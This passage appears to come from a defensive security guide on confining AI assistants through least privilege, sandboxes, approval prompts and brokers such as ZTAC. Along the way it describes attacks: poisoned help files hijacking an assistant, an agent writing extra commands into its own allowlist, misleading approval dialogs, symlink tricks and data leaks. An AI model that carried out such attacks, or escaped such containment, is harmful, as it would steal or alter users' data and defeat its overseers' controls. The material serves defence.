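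In *Storage-based Intrusion Detection*, Pennington, Strunk and colleagues put the monitoring inside the storage device, where it keeps working after an attacker takes over the computer. It can detect several common signs of intrusion, including log tampering, but it would not distinguish a new account number in a spreadsheet from any other edit.

A decoy file is one that nobody has a reason to open, such as a false list of passwords. A monitor raises an alarm if any program opens it, except for backup programs and virus scanners, which open files as part of their normal work. Decoys take little effort to set up and work well against an attacker who searches the whole disk, but they don't detect one who goes directly to the payroll files.

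Security software can also watch the real credential files. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is an alert rule that runs every five minutes. It looks for about 20 AI programs, including Claude, Codex and Copilot, opening or changing files such as saved browser passwords and shell start-up files. The rule has several gaps:

- On Linux it detects when a program creates a file but not when it opens one, so it misses the theft of an existing password file.
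- It recognises AI programs by name, so it can miss a file that the assistant opens through another program.
- Its description mentions private login keys, but version 8 doesn't include their usual file names.
- It doesn't cover the payroll spreadsheet, which isn't a credential file.

A firm can add its own files to the list. Elastic warns that security scanners and programming work can cause false alarms. The rule only raises an alert, so the assistant may have read the file before anyone responds.

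### A change on day 1, found on day 20

Detecting a change helps little if no clean copy is left. A snapshot is a read-only copy of a folder as it was at one moment. Suppose the firm takes one every evening. The assistant changes an account number in the payroll on day 1, and the manager discovers it on the afternoon of day 20. The last clean snapshot is from the evening of day 0.

If the firm keeps snapshots for 14 days, the oldest one left is from day 6, and every remaining copy contains the false number. If it keeps them for 30 days, the snapshot from day 0 remains available for another ten days. In general, a firm has to keep snapshots for at least the time between the change and its discovery, plus the interval between snapshots. Here that is 19 + 1 = 20 days.

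Keeping snapshots for 14 days is a poor choice in practice too. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a yearly report by Google's incident investigators, gives 14 days as the median time that intruders went undetected in 2025, up from 11. If the intruders had changed a file on arrival, a firm with 14 days of snapshots would have lost its last clean copy in about half of these cases. Most of the cases were not attacks on AI assistants, which may take more or less time to discover.

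Even 30 days of snapshots can be too few for a monthly payroll. If the assistant changes an employee's account number the day after payday, the employee may not notice until the next salary fails to arrive, about a month later. By then the last clean snapshot may have expired. Keeping snapshots for 45 or 60 days would leave some margin.

Daily snapshots also miss a change that doesn't last until the evening. A compromised assistant could replace the account number on the morning of payday and put the old one back that afternoon. In *Self-Securing Storage* (2000), Strunk, Goodson and colleagues proposed a storage device that would catch this. It records every request and keeps every old version for a fixed period, whatever the computer tells it to do. The researchers calculated that the disks of the time could hold several weeks of versions.

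Snapshots are only useful if the attacker can't delete them. Mandiant reports that criminal groups now try to prevent victims from recovering. On the invented laptop, the login key also gives access to the backups, so a compromised assistant could destroy them. The firm should keep its snapshots under a separate account that the manager's key and passwords can't open.

### The order of response

The firm should first disconnect the laptop from every network and stop the assistant. Other computers should stop using the shared help folder until somebody has checked it. Leaving the laptop on is better than restarting it, since a planted file may run at start-up. Asking the assistant what happened is pointless, because the attacker may control its answer.

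Next, the firm should use a different computer to replace every credential the assistant could have read. On this laptop, these include the login key and all the passwords saved in the browser. The firm also has to end any open sessions, because a stolen cookie can keep working after a password change. Secrets may also be in unexpected places. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes tests in which a user asks an agent to read a configuration file and save the main findings, and the agent copies passwords into its memory.

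Microsoft advises victims of Storm-2657 to follow the same order, resetting passwords and ending sessions before they correct the payroll and delete the mailbox rules. An attacker who is still logged in could change the account number back.

The firm can then compare the laptop's disk with a snapshot from before the first suspicious change. The comparison should be run from a clean computer, since programs on the laptop may give false results. It should list new and missing files as well as changed ones. Copying old files back over the current ones repairs altered files but leaves planted ones in place. If the firm can't account for all the differences, it is safer to erase the laptop, reinstall its software and copy back only the data.

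Restoring the whole payroll from day 0 would also undo 19 days of legitimate work, such as adding a new employee. The manager can instead compare the snapshots from day 0 and day 1, find the altered number and correct only that. If payday was on day 15, the money has already gone and the firm has to contact its bank.

The firm should restore the assistant's settings from a clean copy and can clear its memory, since a help assistant loses little by forgetting old conversations. If the assistant uses a search index, the firm should rebuild it from the restored files. The firm should also look for documents that staff wrote using the assistant's false answers, because restoring the help folder doesn't correct them. The same attack can happen again if the poisoned help file is still in the folder and the assistant still has all the manager's rights.

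## Granting only the files a task needs

The firm can limit the damage from the next attack by taking away the rights the assistant doesn't need. The rule of *least privilege*, as Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in 1975, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the rights its task needs, was mainly meant to limit damage from accidents and errors. It also limits damage from attacks, because a program can't misuse a right it lacks, whether the cause is a programming mistake or an attacker. Least privilege also shortens an investigation. If an account number in the payroll spreadsheet changes and only one program could have changed it, the firm has to examine only that program instead of every program on the laptop.

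Saltzer and Schroeder pair this with a principle they call fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses all access except what somebody has expressly permitted. Mistakes in a list of permitted files tend to show up in normal use, but if the system permits everything except the files on a list, mistakes tend to stay hidden. Suppose the office manager lists the permitted files and forgets the printer manual. The assistant fails at the first question about the printer, and the manager adds the manual. If the manager instead forbids the payroll spreadsheet, the login key and the browser profile, but forgets an old copy of the payroll in the Downloads folder, everything works normally and nobody notices the gap until an attacker finds it.

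### A grant list for the help assistant

A help assistant needs very little, so its list is short.

| Resource | Grant | What an attacker can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Help folder | Read | Alter a help file |
| Assistant's own program and settings | Read | Plant a false memory or loosen the settings |
| All other files | None | Read or change the payroll spreadsheet or the browser profile |
| Credentials | None | Log in to the firm's server or the manager's webmail |
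| Network | The model service, under the firm's own account | Send data anywhere else |

The assistant on the manager's laptop could reach nine things. With this list it can reach only two, the help files and its own settings, and it can change neither. An attacker who controls it can still make it give wrong answers and can see whatever the manager types into it.

An assistant that can't write anything has no memory between sessions. If the firm wants records of the conversations, a different program can save them where the assistant can't alter them. The model service in the last row normally requires a key, but the assistant can still have no credentials if a separate program holds the key and adds it to each outgoing request. The last row specifies the firm's own account because Cowork leaked files to an attacker's account at a permitted address.

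The list is also safe only if the help folder contains nothing but help files. If one of the 400 files includes the office network password, an assistant with permission to read the folder can read the password too.

Finally, the assistant must not be able to edit the list. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that to determine whether a user could get access to a file, one has to check the user's current permissions and also whether the user can change the permissions or change who is allowed to change them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in Amp, a programming assistant that could write to its own settings file. The file included the list of commands Amp could run without asking, so an injected instruction could make Amp add commands to it. They recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any change.

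### Four ways to grant access

It is simplest to run the assistant under the manager's full account, because nobody has to decide which files it needs. But a compromised assistant can then reach all nine things.

A second way is to give the assistant a separate account and add that account to the permissions of chosen folders. Phones do something similar. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that Android gives each app read and write access only to its own part of the storage. That suits an app that mostly uses files it created, but a help assistant has to read files that other people wrote, so somebody has to choose the folders. The permission applies to every question and lasts until somebody removes it. A compromised assistant can therefore read everything in the permitted folders, even if the current question is about address labels.

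File pickers offer a third way to grant only the files a task needs. When an ordinary program shows an "Open" dialog, the dialog only passes the user's choice to the program. The program then opens the file with rights it already had, which would also have let it open any other file. In the safer design, the program starts without access to the user's files. The operating system displays the dialog, and the user's selection gives the program access to the selected file. Sandboxed apps on macOS work this way. The user doesn't have to answer a security question, because choosing the file is already part of the task. This fits another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, under which people should be able to apply protection correctly as a matter of routine.

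A picker works less well when the user doesn't know which file is needed. The manager asks the assistant about labels to avoid searching through 400 files. The manager could solve this by picking the whole help folder, but picking all of Documents would also work and would expose far more. A compromised assistant could also say it needs the payroll spreadsheet to answer a question about expense claims, and the user might pick it.

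The fourth way is to pass capabilities for a single task. When the manager asks a question, a trusted program gives the assistant a read-only reference to the help folder, then cancels the reference once the answer is complete. The assistant has no reference to the payroll spreadsheet, so it can't open the file even if it has the file's name. Hardy argued for capabilities on this basis. The difficulty is that the trusted program has to identify which files each task needs.

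| Way to grant access | Who decides, and when | What a compromised assistant still reaches |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's full account | Nobody, since the rights come with the account | All nine things |
| Separate account with folder permissions | An administrator, in advance | Everything in the permitted folders, at any time |
| File picker that grants access | The user, during the task | Everything the user has picked, until that access ends |
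| Capabilities for one task | A trusted program, when the task begins | The files passed for that task, until the capabilities expire |

The three narrower grants can protect the payroll only if a sandbox stops the assistant from opening files in some other way and somebody grants access to only the help folder. A separate account is probably the best choice for a help assistant. Its task never changes, so an administrator has to set the permission only once. Capabilities are more useful for an assistant whose tasks vary, since a permission that suits one task may be far too broad for the next.

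### What a Windows agent account can separate

The separate agent accounts that Microsoft has been testing in Windows are a version of the second way. Microsoft documented the current form of the preview in December 2025. Only an administrator can switch the feature on, and doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer. TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* explains that users choose, for each agent, whether it may open the six personal folders always, only after asking, or never. Windows Latest (2025) gave the options only moderate praise, calling them a solution to a problem that Microsoft had created by announcing that AI would have access to users' files.

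The user can choose which agent gets access and how often Windows prompts for permission, but access always covers all six folders. The user can't allow Documents and refuse Pictures, or allow only one folder inside Documents. Access includes both reading and writing files.

If the help files and the payroll spreadsheet are both in Documents, the manager has to grant access to that folder for the help files, which also lets the assistant change an account number in the payroll. "Ask every time" doesn't help much, because a compromised assistant can wait until it has a good reason to ask.

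Moving the payroll spreadsheet out of Documents protects it only if the manager also moves every copy. Last year's version may be on the Desktop, and a copy the accountant emailed is probably in Downloads. Both folders are also among the six.

Moving the help files is easier. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that a user can share files with an agent's account in the same way as with a relative or colleague who uses the computer. The manager could therefore put the help files in a folder outside the six, give the agent's account permission to read it, and choose "Never allow" for the rest. The payroll must not be in a folder that is open to everyone who signs in, such as the public folders, because the agent's account can open those too. If the help folder is new and at the top level of the C: drive, the manager would also have to remove the permission that normally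 lets every signed-in account change its contents.

Under Microsoft's own principles for agents, privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". A single choice that covers six folders is neither granular nor specific, though a user can limit it to one occasion.

Microsoft has since released a finer-grained control called Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. It became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026, as eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported. A developer or administrator declares which files and network destinations an agent may use, and Windows enforces the declaration. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may read and change the website's files, and may read but not change the production server's configuration. It can't open anything else or grant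 itself more access.

A developer could write the help assistant's grant list in this form almost line by line. The office manager probably couldn't, and isn't expected to, because in MXC developers and administrators write the declaration. But the developer of a general-purpose assistant doesn't know where this firm keeps its help files, or that the folder next to them contains the payroll. A small firm without an IT department may have nobody who knows both the product and the files.

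MXC also offers different kinds of containment. In one, Microsoft runs the agent in a session with its own account. In another, the agent's code runs in the user's environment, and the declared policy restricts which files and addresses it can use. An overly broad policy is riskier in the second kind, because the assistant has no separate account to keep it out of the manager's files.

### Why the policy is hard to write

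Agents generally have no developer who sets permissions for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an Android app, whose developer knows what the app is for and selects the permissions it needs from a fixed list. Anyone who doubts the selection can examine the app's code to see what each permission does. An agent has no fixed code of this kind, because its model can carry out a huge range of tasks. The task at hand is defined only by a request in ordinary language, often from somebody with no training in security.

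In the paper's example, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track problems, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could access nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser. Nobody could have written that policy in advance, because the issue number first appears in the request.

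Then the user asks the agent to summarise the same issue. The agent now needs to read but no longer needs to write, so the policy has to change mid-conversation. The system can clear the agent's prompt and derive a new policy from the new request alone. That is safe, but the agent forgets everything it has learned. If the system keeps the prompt, it has to derive the policy from a prompt that contains text from the issue page, and whoever wrote that text may influence the new policy.

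Requests can also leave it unclear which files the assistant may look at. If the manager asks, "How do I claim for last week's train ticket?", the assistant needs the help file on expense claims. It might give a better answer if it could also look at the ticket in Downloads, but the request doesn't show whether the manager would want that. Christodorescu and colleagues see a basic conflict here, because the more an agent decides for itself, the less the user can consent to in advance.

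The Progent system has a special language for rules about individual tool calls. A rule can specify which calls are allowed, under what conditions, and what happens after a refusal. In tests on standard sets of attacks, Progent reduced the attacks' success rate, in one case from 41.2% to 2.2%, while the agents remained about as useful. People can write the rules by hand, which gives firm guarantees but takes work. A language model can instead generate them from the task, but then they are only as reliable as the model's interpretation of the request.

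Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that existing systems are better at enforcing a policy than at working out what it should be. They suggest a policy assistant that would ask the user about gaps in a request. For now, vendors mostly leave users to work out the policy themselves. OpenAI, for example, advises in documentation they quote: "Enable only the connectors needed for the current task." Users who follow this advice are applying least privilege by hand, and they have to remember to switch the connectors off again.

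The help assistant avoids most of these difficulties because every question needs the same folder, however the manager words it. If the firm also let it submit expense claims, it would need a combination of receipts, bank details and access to the accounting system that depended on the claim.

### Approval as a grant

When nobody can write the policy in advance, many products ask the user for permission during the task. A user who clicks "Allow" grants access just as an administrator does by editing a folder's permissions, but has only a few seconds to think about it. Saltzer and Schroeder called such a step a *prescript*, a rule that somebody must follow before getting access, so that a person can judge whether the access is necessary.

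People seldom refuse permission prompts. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), though most of those requests were probably harmless. The experiment in which only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command is better evidence of carelessness. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

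The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing prompts with its automatic classifier. But even if people were three times as careful with their own files, they would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow a whole programming language, such as Python, at another 43%. Allowing a whole language is hardly narrower than allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. In addition, 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of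 interactive sessions started with prompts off.

A rule that allows a command by name can be too broad even when the command looks harmless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in which Claude Code checked only the name of a network testing command before letting it run without approval. The command could contact any address, so it could be used to send data out. They recommend restricting the destination as well as the command name.

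Users examine some questions more carefully than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than security. Still, plans come up less often and describe something the user cares about, so asking fewer, larger questions may be a good idea.

Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have added little protection in the experiment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so both checks together would have stopped 943, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended requiring two keys for important actions so that no single mistake is enough, but a second key protects much less if the person holding it nearly always approves.

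Weaker evidence from real use also favours the classifier. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. It still missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

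An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the choice users had before. They could turn off the prompts, which is unsafe in most situations, or use a sandbox, which is safe but needs new settings for each new ability. Keeping those settings current is real work for a programmer whose tools change every week. A help assistant needs almost no upkeep, because its grant list never changes. The system can let it read any help file and refuse everything else without asking anyone. If the assistant looks up five files for each of 40 questions a day, that spares the manager 200 prompts a day. A request for any other file is so unusual that the firm should treat it as a sign of trouble.

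### Approving the file and not its name

An approval protects the user only if the action that follows is the one the user saw. A dialog that says "Edit settings file?" may not be enough, because a file name in one folder can point to a file somewhere else, and the file it points to can change a second later.

In *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (July 2026), Mascellino reported that approval dialogs in six programming assistants could misrepresent which file an edit would change. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated this as a flaw and fixed it. Anthropic replied that users who trust a folder and approve an edit are responsible for that decision. That argument is reasonable when the dialog describes the edit correctly, but much less convincing when the user couldn't see which file would change.

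Before the approval dialog appears, a trusted program should therefore follow the name to the actual file and find its location. The dialog should show that location and whether the request is to read, change or send the file. For a change, it should also show the new contents, and for a send, the recipient. The trusted program should write this description from the facts, because a compromised assistant would describe a harmful request as safe.

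If the user agrees, the program opens that same file and gives the assistant access to the open file, rather than passing back a name to be looked up again. In effect, the click creates a capability for one file and one action. If the assistant changes any part of the request, such as the recipient, the program has to ask again.

The approval should also expire. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, and they were sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. "Don't ask again" does this, so an approval the user gave for a harmless request still applies after an attacker has taken control of the assistant.

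### Low-risk tasks only, or wider use within limits

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad access. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since it may be safer to use an ordinary program or drop the task.

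A hypothetical purchasing agent illustrates the danger. To save trouble, its owners give it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and they review its permissions only once, when they install it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments through the agent. The records look normal because a trusted account did everything.

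Most of the agencies' detailed advice is about limiting what an agent can access and for how long. An agent should get a credential only when it needs one, and the credential should expire when the job is finished. The system should check permission at each request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that was appropriate when the agent started. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

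Microsoft says that customers feel they can either give agents unrestricted access and hope for the best, or block them and lose the benefits, and that "Neither option is acceptable." It proposes letting agents do valuable work inside enforced limits. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes than others. That figure may overstate the benefit, because keen users are likely to adopt a new mode first.

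Being too strict can also weaken security, because a rule that people routinely evade may protect less than a looser one that they follow. Gusto, a payroll and personnel software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks entirely.

The two positions are closer than they first appear, because the agencies accept that an organisation can widen an agent's access in stages as it gains experience, and narrow it again after failures. They want evidence before each step, and put the ability to contain and reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. Microsoft is more willing to rely on containment from the start.

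The risk of a task also depends on what the agent can reach while doing it. Answering questions about address labels is risky on the manager's laptop because the assistant can also open the payroll, even though the task sounds like the low-risk work the agencies have in mind. With the grant list, the same task meets the agencies' standard, and the assistant loses only its memory.

The agencies' advice is more restrictive when the task itself requires sensitive data. An assistant that prepares the monthly payroll has to read salaries and account numbers, so the agencies would rule out that use for now. A firm that uses one anyway could let it read the payroll and write a draft in a separate folder, but not change the original or contact the bank. A person would then compare the account numbers with last month's and make the payment.

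## Enforcing the limits in the operating system

If the assistant's own program checks the grant list, an attacker who controls that program can skip the check and open the payroll spreadsheet, even if the office manager wrote the list perfectly. Software outside the assistant therefore has to enforce the list, and it has to cover every way the assistant can reach a file. Blocking the assistant's file-reading tool from opening the spreadsheet does little good if the assistant can also run a command that copies it.

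### Confining helper applications in 1996

Web browsers in the mid-1990s passed many kinds of file to separate viewers called helper applications. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) looked for a way to protect users from downloaded files that took over these viewers. One viewer, Ghostscript, displayed documents written in PostScript, a full programming language, so it had to run instructions from untrusted files to display them. Older versions of Ghostscript let a hostile document read or change the user's files.

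Rewriting the viewers was unrealistic. Ghostscript alone had more than 60,000 lines of code, and repairing large programs one flaw at a time had been "a losing battle". Ordinary file permissions didn't help, because a viewer ran under the user's account with all the user's rights. A firewall would have had to understand every file format. The researchers decided against changing the operating system, since few users could install such a change and a mistake in it might expose the whole machine.

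They left the viewers unchanged and restricted what the viewers could get from the operating system. A program can calculate anything in its own memory, but to open a file, contact another computer or start another program, it has to send a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor that controls these requests controls nearly everything the program can do to the rest of the machine.

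The Janus monitor ran as a separate process. It used a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system to pause the viewer at certain system calls, compared each call with a policy, and then allowed or cancelled it. Janus refused everything that the policy didn't expressly allow. It also monitored any program the viewer started, so the viewer couldn't use another program to avoid the limits. Under the sample policy, a viewer could use one working folder, read a few shared system files and draw in its own window.

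Janus checked a file when the viewer opened it and let later reads and writes run at full speed. Goldberg and colleagues played nine films and displayed seven documents, 50 times each with Janus and 50 times without, and found no significant slowdown. Janus had only about 2,100 lines of code, few enough for an expert to read in full. In *Secure Environment Java Security* (1998), Brewer, one of Janus's designers, told students that security code has to be separate from the program it guards, because ordinary programs will have bugs and a bug in the security code is a security hole.

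A second language model could judge each request in place of fixed rules. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* compares the two methods on a set of attacks and 120 harmless programming actions. The small model Qwen3-4B, acting as the judge, blocked every attack but also refused 118 of the harmless actions. The fixed checks refused none of the harmless actions, and they blocked 93.9% of the attacks before the researchers adjusted the checks to the test. A typical decision took the fixed checks about 32 microseconds and the model 142 milliseconds. A larger model would probably judge much better, but a fixed rule can determine exactly whether a file is inside the help folder, so that check doesn't need a model.

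*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft reached a similar view with its Azure SRE Agent. Human review made the agent safer but less independent, while permanent credentials preserved its independence but increased the risk. Microsoft moved the control from the model to the software around it.

### Five places to run an assistant

The limits can apply to a single process, or the assistant can have a whole computer to itself. In the table, a container is a package that gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. A small virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. The start-up times are approximate and come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026).

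| Where the assistant runs | What this separates | Cost | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The files and connections one program may use | 6–30 ms to start | The kernel, and often the user's account and desktop |
| Separate session | Account, desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse input | Another account to manage | The kernel, and any folder both accounts can open |
| Container | The program's view of files, processes and network | About 300 ms to start, and a package to maintain | The kernel |
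| Small virtual machine | The kernel | About 100 ms to start | The hardware and the hypervisor |
| Separate computer | The whole machine | A second machine to buy or rent, and to keep updated | The network, and any online accounts used on both |

Sandbox start-up time matters for an assistant that runs dozens of commands a minute, each in a fresh sandbox, but hardly matters for one that starts once a day.

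The first three options rely on the host's kernel, so one flaw in it could defeat any of them. An attacker in a virtual machine would also have to get past the hypervisor. Microsoft recommends small virtual machines for agents that handle sensitive data or run outside code, and mentions research showing that language models are becoming able to escape sandboxes.

The choice of folders matters at least as much as the type of barrier. A virtual machine connected to all of Documents exposes the payroll, while a process sandbox limited to the help folder protects it unless the kernel has a flaw. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine but still leaked a loan estimate, because the user had connected the folder that held it. A separate computer can fail in the same way. If the manager signs in to webmail there, a compromised assistant may be able to read the mail without access to the laptop.

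### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), the Windows control where a developer lists the files and network addresses an agent may use, can apply one policy through several of these barriers. Microsoft began with process sandboxes and separate sessions, and planned to add small virtual machines and Linux containers later. It suggests process sandboxes for programming assistants, which have to respond quickly, and sessions for long tasks that run alongside the user's work. In a separate session, the assistant can't read what the manager copies to the clipboard or send false clicks to the manager's windows. Microsoft also rents out cloud computers for agents, and a company can discard such a computer after a compromise.

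According to *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the developer can choose to put just the code that the model writes, a plugin, the harness or the whole agent inside the container. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a programming assistant, uses MXC for generated code. Containing only the generated code is enough if a poisoned help file misleads the model but the harness still works properly. If a malicious plugin takes over the harness, however, the attacker is already outside the container. The whole assistant on the manager's laptop therefore needs to run inside the container.

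In June 2026, Microsoft warned on the project's page that some of the policies generated by MXC's first public preview allowed too much, and that nobody should treat MXC as a security boundary yet. On Windows, developers also couldn't yet forbid particular paths or limit connections to particular hosts. MXC became generally available in October, and a firm that wrote policies for the preview should test them again on the released version. Companies could not yet manage MXC's process containers centrally, but *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that they would "soon" be able to do so through Intune, Microsoft's device management service.

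### Sandlock

Sandlock is an open-source process sandbox for Linux that needs no administrator rights. It has the kernel enforce rules that can be settled before the program starts, such as which folders the program may read. When a decision depends on what the program is doing, such as which page of a website it requests, the kernel pauses the program and a trusted supervisor decides. Sandlock refuses any request that neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely.

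When a program tries to connect to a network address, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address from the program's memory, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. This avoids an old weakness of monitors that intercept system calls. If a monitor approves the address in the program's memory and lets the program continue, the program can change the address before the kernel reads it.

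Sandlock can also hold back changes to files. The program works with the changed versions, but the real files stay as they were unless somebody accepts the changes, which can also be discarded. If the firm wanted an assistant to correct help files as well as read them, the manager could compare the old and new text before accepting the corrections.

Wang and Zheng measured how much Sandlock slows programs on an ordinary Linux workstation. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a very short program, and the container system Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock. Redis, a fast database, handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed. When Sandlock's supervisor had to check every network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20.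 This delay would not be noticeable with an AI model, which takes at least a tenth of a second to answer.

The evidence that Sandlock contains an attacker is weaker. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as whether a program could read outside its folders or contact an address that wasn't on its list, and all ten gave the result the policy required. This confirms that the rules work in simple cases, but the tests didn't include a determined attempt to escape. Wang and Zheng also assume that the harness is trustworthy. An agent can give up some of its own access after it starts, but the supervisor covers only the commands the agent launches. Wang and Zheng still recommend a small virtual machine for programs from hostile strangers who share one machine.

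### A file's name and the file itself

People write rules about files by name, such as "the assistant may read anything in the help folder", but the operating system keeps a file separate from its name. On macOS and Linux, each file on a disk has an identifying number, and a folder is essentially a list that matches names to numbers. Windows works similarly. A check of the name can therefore approve one file while the program opens another.

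Links are the most common reason that a name in a permitted folder can open a forbidden file. A symbolic link is a small file that contains the name of another file. If labels.txt in the help folder is a symbolic link to the payroll spreadsheet, a program that opens labels.txt gets the salaries. A hard link is a second name for the same file, with the same identifying number. Both names refer directly to the file, so following one doesn't reveal the other. However, the system keeps a count of each file's names, and a count above one is a warning that the file may also have a name outside the permitted folder.

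Letter case causes a simpler mismatch. Windows and macOS normally treat PAYROLL.XLSX and payroll.xlsx as the same name, but a rule that compares the exact characters treats them as different.

The file that a name refers to can also change between the check and the use. A monitor looks up labels.txt, finds an ordinary help file and approves a program's request to open it. Another program then replaces labels.txt with a link before the first program opens it. The approval was correct when the monitor gave it, but the first program now opens the link's target instead of the help file.

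Programmers have known about these problems for decades, as Commey points out, but an AI agent makes them more pressing because an attacker can direct it to create misleading names on demand. Read-only access to the help folder prevents the assistant from creating such names there. A colleague with write access to a shared folder, or whoever supplied the folder, could still leave a link in it.

The same mismatch occurs with commands. A rule may approve a command by its name, even though the command's options determine what it does. The mismatch also occurs with approvals. In six programming assistants, the approval dialogs could misrepresent which file an edit would change.

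### Checking the file that the program will use

The repair is to make the decision about the file instead of its name, and then to use only that file. ZTAC, the containment system that Commey built for programming assistants, reads a file in roughly this way:

1. **Resolve the name.** Follow it through any links to the file it leads to now. Record where that file is and its identifying number.
2. **Decide on the file found.** Compare its real location with the rules, ignoring letter case. Refuse if it lies outside the permitted folder, and ask a person if it has more than one hard link.
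3. **Open it without following links.** Start at the permitted folder and go down the recorded path one folder at a time. Stop if any part of the path has become a link.
4. **Confirm that it is the same file.** Compare the opened file's number with the recorded one, and refuse if they differ.

The program then reads through the handle it has just opened and never looks up the name again. Renaming or replacing labels.txt at this point doesn't change what the program reads, because the handle stays attached to the original file. The third step prevents a new link from leading the program out of the folder, and the fourth detects if labels.txt has been replaced with another ordinary file in the folder.

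Writing is harder to make safe. ZTAC puts the new contents in a temporary file and then moves that file into the target's place. If the target has become a link, the move replaces the link and leaves the file it points to unchanged. A short gap remains between confirming the target and replacing it. ZTAC handles one request at a time and doesn't let any program it started for the assistant run during the gap, but it can't stop the manager's word processor from changing the folder then.

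A firm could also avoid most of the problem by running the assistant in a virtual machine that contains only a copy of the help folder. No file name inside it can then lead to the payroll, because the payroll isn't there. The program that makes the copy must still check the files with the same care. If it runs with the manager's permissions and follows a link to the payroll, it will copy the salaries into the virtual machine. But it only has to check each file when the folder changes, not every time the assistant reads one.

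### The broker in ZTAC

A compromised assistant can't be trusted to carry out these steps, so ZTAC gives them to a broker, a trusted program that receives the assistant's requests and carries out those it allows. A broker that skipped these steps could become a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler did.

ZTAC places the assistant's whole program in a process sandbox called a cell. The program can load its own code, read a key that identifies it and send requests to the broker. It can't open the files in its own working folder, use the network or start other programs, but it can still check whether a file exists and how large it is. Even its connection to the language model goes through the broker, and Commey recommends keeping the model service's key in the broker.

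Suppose the assistant asks to read labels.txt. The broker first checks that the request has a valid signature, is recent and has not been sent before. These checks are necessary even on one laptop, because any program running under the manager's account can contact the broker. The broker then resolves the name and compares the result with its policy, which can allow the request, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. If the policy allows it, the broker writes an entry in a log protected by a chain of hashes. It then opens and reads the file and records the outcome.

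If the broker holds a request, the person sees the file that the name actually leads to. An approval applies only to that assistant's request for that file, works once and expires after ten minutes.

If the assistant asks the broker to run a Python script, the script could open files without going through the broker. ZTAC therefore turns the broker's file rules into a sandbox for every program the broker starts. The sandbox is stricter than the broker, since it blocks the network, prevents the program from starting others, and refuses anything the broker would have held for approval.

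ZTAC's default policy has 26 rules about files. Some hold requests for likely credentials and for changes to files that other programs will later run. The broker refuses access to anything outside the working folder, but allows access to any file inside it that no rule covers. This departs from Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. Allowing by default would be reasonable for a folder that contains only help files, but a programmer's folder may contain a secret under a name that no rule covers.

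### A test with 74 attacks

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks that stood in for a fully compromised assistant. After each attack, the test checked its actual effects, such as whether a planted secret had reached a server or a file outside the working folder had changed. Commey compared ZTAC with other set-ups, including an allowlist, which permits named tools, commands and addresses, and an allowlist combined with a sandbox like those that current products put around commands. Commey also measured how much ordinary programming work each set-up could complete.

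| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Held for a person | Single operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist | 66 | 0 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
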